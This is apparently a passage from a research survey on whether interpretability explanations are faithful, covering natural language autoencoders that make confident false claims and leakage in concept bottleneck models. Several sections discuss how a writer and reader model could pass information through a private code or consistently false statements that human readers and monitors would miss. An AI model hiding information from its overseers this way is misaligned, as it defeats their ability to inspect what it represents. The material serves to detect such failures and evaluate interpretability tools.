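NLA texts often contain false statements about the passage that the target was reading. For example, one text falsely stated that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the checkable claims and judge whether they were true. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading the texts for their themes.

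They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false. Deleting false claims related to the passage worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones, which suggests that the reader can get information from a false statement.

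Extra training does not seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same as the FVE rose. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that false claims increased as reconstruction improved. The texts also became more useful to an independent language model making predictions from them, so training can add real information and false claims at the same time.

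The writer and reader might also develop a private code, for example in the choice of words or the order of paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so little of the information depends on the exact wording.

These tests can't detect a code that relies on the meaning of false statements. If the writer always described passages about Korean history as Portuguese cookery, the reader could learn what this meant, and the code would survive translation into French. The FVE fell substantially when the researchers removed contradictory claims from the texts. They point out that this also removes information, so the fall is not clear evidence of a code. But it suggests that the reader was using some claims that a person would have dismissed as inconsistent.

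### Training that starts from false descriptions

In 2026, another group tested directly whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only what Claude wrote for the warm start. For one NLA, they told Claude to identify each passage's important features and then write something related but false. For example, for a passage about Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

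After training, the group ran both NLAs on 1,000 new passages. Claude Opus 4.8 split the resulting texts into claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1 for how true it was of the passage. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausibility after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
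| Plausibility at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible, the NLA with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA. Even in the ordinary NLA, the claims became less plausible as reconstruction improved.

Training did remove some kinds of useless content. In another run, every description in the warm start ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. It took up space in a text of at most 150 tokens, and because it was the same for every activation, it carried no information about any of them. A false claim that changes with the passage can carry information, so training puts less pressure on the model to remove it.

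The group suggests two explanations for the high FVE. One is that a few true statements account for most of it. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and the last paragraph of an NLA's text usually describes that word. Earlier work found that deleting this paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely affected it. An NLA trained using only the last paragraph of Claude's descriptions reached an FVE of 0.67.

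The other explanation is that the false claims vary with the passage in a pattern the reader learns to decode, as in the example of Korean history and Portuguese cookery.

The result for the last paragraph favours the first explanation, but it comes from a quick experiment with fewer training steps. The last paragraph also contains more than the quoted word, so some of the 0.67 could come from false claims within it. Both explanations are probably partly right. For a passage about exercise equipment, the NLA with the false start wrote about a book on exercise. It got the theme and the last word fragment right, but most of the rest wrong.

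If the first explanation is mainly right, a high FVE is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who runs an NLA on a passage already knows its last word. As with the currency questions, a text can score well by repeating information from the input, even if we learn little from it about what the model was doing with that input.

These experiments used one small model and a fifth of the training documents that Anthropic used for the same model. The plausibility scores also depend on an automated judge, which compared the claims with the passage because nobody knows what the activation contains. A claim that is false of the passage could occasionally be true of the activation, for instance if the target had represented the passage incorrectly.

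Anthropic reported much higher figures for its Opus 4.6 version. The passage supported 64% of that version's claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Larger models may therefore produce more truthful texts, but the comparison is rough because the two groups used different judges and passages. The Opus version also made more plausible claims despite reconstructing activations less accurately (its FVE was lower, at 0.61).

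### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that all of this follows from the training objective. Reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and a text can pass that test while misdescribing what the activation does. Readers can mistake such a text for a true description, which they would not do with a serial number that identifies a bird.

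*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this difference. A stand-in for the reader matched each text to the right activation out of 40 95.0% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. When the texts contained one altered, verifiably false claim, it succeeded 94.9% of the time. The false claim increased the error of the rebuilt activation by 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees when the text for a different activation was used.

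The penalty is so small because the false claim moved the reader's output in a direction nearly perpendicular to its existing error, which is the difference between the output and the true activation. If the existing error has length 1 and the false claim adds a perpendicular error of length 0.1, the total error has length √(1 + 0.01), or about 1.005, an increase of only half a percent.

Picking one activation out of 40 takes only 5.3 bits, and a rough idea of the topic may be enough if the conversations are about different things. The high success rate is therefore weak evidence that the details are accurate, so *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. It also compares the scores of the reader trained with the writer to those of an independent reader.

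People who use an NLA are independent readers too. Training pairs many of the writer's texts with the activations they came from, so the trained reader can learn to ignore a false detail or use it as a clue. A person who has only the text takes the detail as true.

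## How to test what an encoding itself carries

An explanation can seem to work because of information that its named concepts don't contain. Some tests measure this extra information. Others remove one possible source of it and check whether accuracy falls.

### An invented example with eight classes

Suppose a model sorts photographs into eight equally common classes using two yes/no concepts, "red" and "round". The true concepts split the classes into four pairs, so two classes are red and round, two are red but not round, and so on. The 2^k/N limit means that predictions based only on the true concepts can be right at most 50% of the time, yet the model's reported accuracy is 80%.

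Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the surplus

Λ = max(A_model − A_true, 0),

where A_true is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that sees only the true concepts. Here the surplus is 30 points. They make an exception for models with a deliberate side channel, such as unnamed scores.

Before looking for a leak, we should check the accuracy limit. If one member of each pair accounted for 80% of that pair's photographs, a model could reach 80% accuracy by always naming the more common member.

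If the classes are equally common, the next step is to round both scores to 0 or 1 and train a new reader on them, since the old reader might do badly only because it has never seen exact zeros and ones. Two rounded scores form only four codes, so no reader can exceed 50% accuracy using them alone. If each rounded score is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other, the limit falls to 40.5%. If accuracy stays at 80%, the reader must be getting information from somewhere other than the scores.

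If accuracy falls to 50%, the extra information was in the decimals, and rounding one score at a time shows which scores' decimals held it. For example, the score for "red" might be 0.1 or 0.4 for things that are not red, and 0.6 or 0.9 for things that are. If the choice between the two levels indicates the right member of the pair 80% of the time, rounding only the "red" score lowers accuracy to 50%, while rounding only the "round" score changes nothing. If rounding either score alone lowers accuracy to 50%, the reader was combining the decimals of both.

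### Measuring the extra information in bits

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure what all the scores together add for someone who already knows the true concepts:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here y is the answer, c the true concepts, ĉ the model's scores, and H the remaining uncertainty. In the example, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about the answer, and the leaky score reduces this to 0.72 bits, so the leakage is 0.28 bits.

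Parisini and colleagues instead look at one concept at a time. Their concepts-task leakage score is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

The true value of "red" carries one bit of information about the answer, and the leaky score carries 1.28. The eight classes are equally likely, so H(y) is three bits and the CTL for "red" is 0.28/3, or about 0.09. The CTL for "round" is zero, which brings the average over both concepts to about 0.05. CTL can therefore be small even when the surplus is large.

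The table compares three ways the model could have reached 80%. In the second, each score's decimals look random on their own, and only the decimals of all the scores together identify the right member of the pair.

| Source of the extra information | Surplus | I(y; ĉ \| c) | Average CTL | Best accuracy after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimals of one score | 30 points | 0.28 bits | 0.05 | 50% |
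| Decimals of both scores combined | 30 points | 0.28 bits | 0 | 50% |
| A route that bypasses the scores | 30 points | 0 bits | 0 | 80% |

CTL misses the combined decimals because it measures each score separately, and neither information measure detects a bypass. If the true concepts determine the answer, the surplus and the measure of Makonnen and colleagues are always zero, however much the scores leak. This happens on CUB, where the majority vote gives every species its own list of attributes. CTL can still detect leakage there, because a score for one attribute may reveal more about the species than the attribute does.

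The surplus on CUB therefore depends on which labels we treat as true. Saralajew and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on the original annotations of individual photographs, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy. Many concept bottleneck models have reported accuracies above 70%, a surplus of over 30 points. Saralajew and colleagues caution that 37.5% is not a strict limit, since a single crowdworker annotated each photograph and a model may recover visual details that yes/no answers leave out.

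All of these information measures have to be estimated. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores, then compare their average log losses. They tested this method on synthetic data with 30 levels of leakage. The estimates mostly fell as leakage decreased, but the choice of classifier affected them considerably. A few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

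Parisini and colleagues also have an interconcept leakage score, which measures whether two scores share more information than the true concepts do:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the name ICL for a slightly different formula, which subtracts first and then divides by the entropies of the predicted concepts. Suppose two true concepts are each present half the time and share 0.5 bits of information. The model predicts each of them only a quarter of the time, and its predictions also share 0.5 bits. The first formula gives 0.12 and the second gives zero, so we can't compare ICL values from different papers without checking which formula each paper uses.

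### Keeping only the weakly related concepts

Debole and colleagues measure leakage without estimating information. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to k, they train one linear classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for them. The gap at ℓ is the second classifier's F1 score (an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1) minus the first's. Then

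LEAK = (1/kZ) × the sum of max(gap, 0) over all ℓ,

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 score with true values. If three concepts give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 with true values, and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 with predicted ones, the average gap is 0.133, Z is 0.333 and LEAK is 0.4.

Weakly related concepts should be nearly useless for predicting the answer, so good predictions from their scores indicate a leak. The test largely misses a leak in the concept most strongly related to the answer, because that concept is added only at the last step. A weak correlation also doesn't always mean a concept is irrelevant. For example, if the answer is "yes" only when two concepts are both present or both absent, neither concept correlates with the answer when all four combinations are equally common, but together they determine it.

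### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed two impurity scores in 2023 that test whether the score for one concept reveals others. For the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), a small network tries to predict the true value of concept j from the model's representation of concept i. Its AUC goes into a table π(ĉ, c), and a second table, π(c, c), holds the same figures for the true concepts. As Parisini and colleagues give it, the score is

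OIS = (2/k) ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖,

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Parisini and colleagues found high OIS values even for hard models, which by their definition cannot leak. One likely reason is that the OIS squares differences, so it increases even when a score predicts another concept less well than the true concept would, and therefore carries less information. OIS values also varied a lot across repeated measurements of the same model, since each measurement requires training new networks.

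The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) tests whether a group of representations that excludes a concept can still predict it. NIS was also high for hard models and tended to be lower for models with more leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses lower OIS and NIS values as evidence that its method reduces leakage. These results make that evidence weak unless another measure supports it.

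Neither impurity score looks at the answer, so an ideal OIS would be zero in all three rows of the eight-class table. The same is true of DCI disentanglement, which Debole and colleagues use to measure entanglement. They train a model to predict the true concepts from the scores, and let P_ij be the share of score i's importance that goes to concept j. The disentanglement of score i is

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_k P_ij.

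This value is 1 if the score helps predict only one concept and 0 if it helps predict all of them equally. A score that mixes its concept with something outside the list, such as the photograph's background, can still get a 1.

Parisini and colleagues compared the measures by how well each predicted the accuracy a model loses to leakage when its scores are replaced by the true values. The correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and was statistically significant on all eight datasets. For OIS, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82 and was significant on only three. These results favour CTL, but this loss of accuracy is an imperfect standard because a model can leak and still respond well to corrections.

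### Completeness and random explanations

Completeness has two meanings in this literature. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a concept list complete if I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, so that someone who knows the true concepts learns nothing more about the answer from the input. In 2020 Yeh and colleagues proposed a score for something else, how much of a trained model's accuracy a set of concept vectors preserves:

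completeness = (A_concepts − A_guess) / (A_model − A_guess).

A_concepts is the accuracy when a small trained network converts the concept scores back into an activation and the original model finishes the calculation.

The two kinds of completeness can give opposite results. Under the second formula, the eight-class model's original scores get 1 because they preserve all 80% accuracy, while the rounded scores get (50 − 12.5)/(80 − 12.5), or 0.56. Leakage therefore increases the second kind of completeness, even though the two true concepts are incomplete in the first sense.

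The small trained network causes another problem. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), Kumar and Ahuja tested several measures on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. Each explanation consisted of concept vectors and a number for how important each concept was to each class. They started with a perfect explanation, which used the weights of the model's own final layer, then randomised the importances, and finally the vectors as well.

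They compared the existing measures with their own, called SURF. SURF requires no training. It multiplies each concept's score by that concept's importance and adds up the results. Its probability error, which ranges from 0 to 1, is half the sum of |p − p̂| over all classes, where p is the model's probability and p̂ is the one from the explanation.

| Explanation | Same top class, Yeh and colleagues' reader | Same top class, SURF | Probability error, SURF |
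|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random importances and vectors | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

The trained reader did far better with a random explanation than with a perfect one. It had about a million adjustable numbers, so a good result is weak evidence about the explanation it started from. Checking only the top class is also not enough, as the second row shows. With random importances, SURF's reader still identified the model's top class 97.5% of the time, although its probabilities were badly wrong.

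Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods for finding concept vectors, using about five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest probability error, at 0.195. The subspace method of Vielhaben and colleagues had an error of 0.426, though it matched the model's top class 99.4% of the time. SURF works only for a model's final layer. It tests whether an explanation reproduces the model's outputs, not whether the concepts have the right names, and the perfect explanation in the table contains no names.

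They also criticise tests that delete the most important concepts and measure how far accuracy falls. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it, and can produce activations that the model never normally encounters and that make its behaviour unpredictable. The two kinds of test can rank methods differently. A newer version of the subspace method did better than the original in a deletion test, but with SURF the original did better once both used more than a few concepts.

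### Nine controls

Measures need true concept labels or a specified model output for comparison, and free-text explanations often have neither. Controls can work without them. The controls here are ordered roughly from tests on existing scores to tests that need new readers or new data.

| Control | Error it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replace the concepts with random ones | The answer doesn't depend on what the concepts mean | Real concepts that do better only because their vectors are more varied |
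| 2. Round scores to 0 or 1 and retrain the reader | Information in the decimals | Information in the pattern of zeros and ones |
| 3. Cap the number of concepts used | Information spread over many weak scores | Information in which concepts training selects |
| 4. Remove class names from prompts and labels | The name identifies the class | A concept assigned to only one class, which works like a name |
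| 5. Swap the reader | A code that only one reader understands | A shortcut that several models have learned |
| 6. Give the reader the input without the code | The reader can answer from the input alone | Knowledge that a code only has to trigger |
| 7. Paraphrase the explanation | Information in the wording | False statements used consistently as a code |
| 8. Edit one concept | The answer doesn't follow the named concept | Scores that respond well to edits but measure something else |
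| 9. Test unseen combinations | The model recognises a familiar class and fills in its usual concepts | Shortcuts that still work on the new examples |

In the eight-class example, a cap would not help because there are only two concepts. If rounding left accuracy at 80%, the fourth and sixth controls would be useful because they test for a class name or a direct route from the photograph. If rounding removed the surplus, swapping in a reader from a separately trained model would show whether the decimals formed a private code. The surplus would disappear if they did, and remain if both models had learned the same cue.

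### Rounding and corrections on invented robots

Checking controls on real data is difficult because nobody knows exactly which concepts determine the answer. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues therefore built synthetic benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* (2026). In one, a model classifies pictures of robots into two types, which the researchers defined with a rule based on features such as the shape of the head or feet.

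Researchers trained one concept bottleneck model on concept labels from CLIP. It was 71.9% accurate, but replacing all the scores it was unsure about with the true values lowered its accuracy to 53.6%. This could mean that the scores leaked extra information, or that the reader had learned CLIP's version of each concept, which differs from the true one. To distinguish the two, the researchers rounded the model's own scores to 0 or 1. This changed none of its answers about the concepts, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model must have relied on the exact values of its scores. Because the researchers kept the original reader, some of the fall may come from giving it values unlike those it was trained on. Repeating the test with a retrained reader would rule this out.

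With the true concepts from the rule, the same kind of model improved from 84.5% to 92.0% after corrections, and it gained more from replacing its answers with the true values than from rounding them. Comparing the two separates the effect of correcting a concept from the effect of rounding it.

However, a small gain from corrections doesn't necessarily indicate leakage. In one test, Skirzyński and colleagues stopped a model from using the concept "has knees", which it could not detect. The model's accuracy without corrections rose, but correcting every concept then added only one or two points, compared with about eight before. Correcting "has knees" could no longer help, because the reader no longer used that concept.

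Corrections also cannot supply a concept that is missing from the list. In another test, the concept list named the six foot shapes that appeared in training, not whether the feet were pointed or flat. Four in ten test robots had other foot shapes. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model was right on 77% of those robots, compared with 92% of the rest. A concept embedding model encoded the missing distinction in its vectors. A classifier trained on the vectors of robots with new feet identified it correctly 99% of the time, but classifiers trained on robots with familiar feet were right only 30% to 90% of the time. Finding information in a representation therefore doesn't show that the model can use it.

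Skirzyński and colleagues say their benchmarks are for diagnosing models rather than ranking them. Real tasks are messier, so the specific accuracies may not hold for them.

### Models that pass one control and fail another

CUB illustrates the risk of relying on a single control. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) swapped concept detectors between separately trained models. The swap drop is A_aa − A_ba, where A_aa is the accuracy of reader a with its own concept detector and A_ba is its accuracy with detector b.

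For five jointly trained models on CUB, accuracy dropped by only 0.49 points on average, and the detectors gave the same yes/no answer 95.7% of the time. On simple coloured shapes, the test did reveal private codes. When the concept labels were given less weight in training, the models stayed almost perfectly accurate with their own readers, but their accuracy fell to chance when the readers were swapped.

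The CUB result shows that the models share a code, but not that each entry represents the attribute it is named after. All five detectors may recognise the species and fill in its list of attributes. Rounding can't reveal this either, because the list is enough to identify the species. When given the correct zeros and ones, the readers were at least 98.2% accurate.

Saralajew and colleagues tested for this problem by restricting each feature to a small patch of the photograph. A new classifier's accuracy at identifying species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, which suggests that much of the information had come from outside the relevant body part. The restriction did not solve the problem, because scores for the wings, body and tail often relied on patches showing the head. In a concept embedding model, covering the relevant body part barely changed the scores.

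A more direct test is to change one attribute of a familiar bird species, such as the colour of its wings. A detector that relies on the wings should then change its output, while one that relies on the species should not. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) built *SUB*, a set of 38,400 synthetic images, for this test. Each image shows one of 33 bird classes from CUB with one attribute replaced by one from a list of 45. Concept bottleneck models did poorly at identifying the correct attributes. Some of their mistakes may be due to the images being synthetic, so a fair test should also include generated images of the same birds with their usual attributes.
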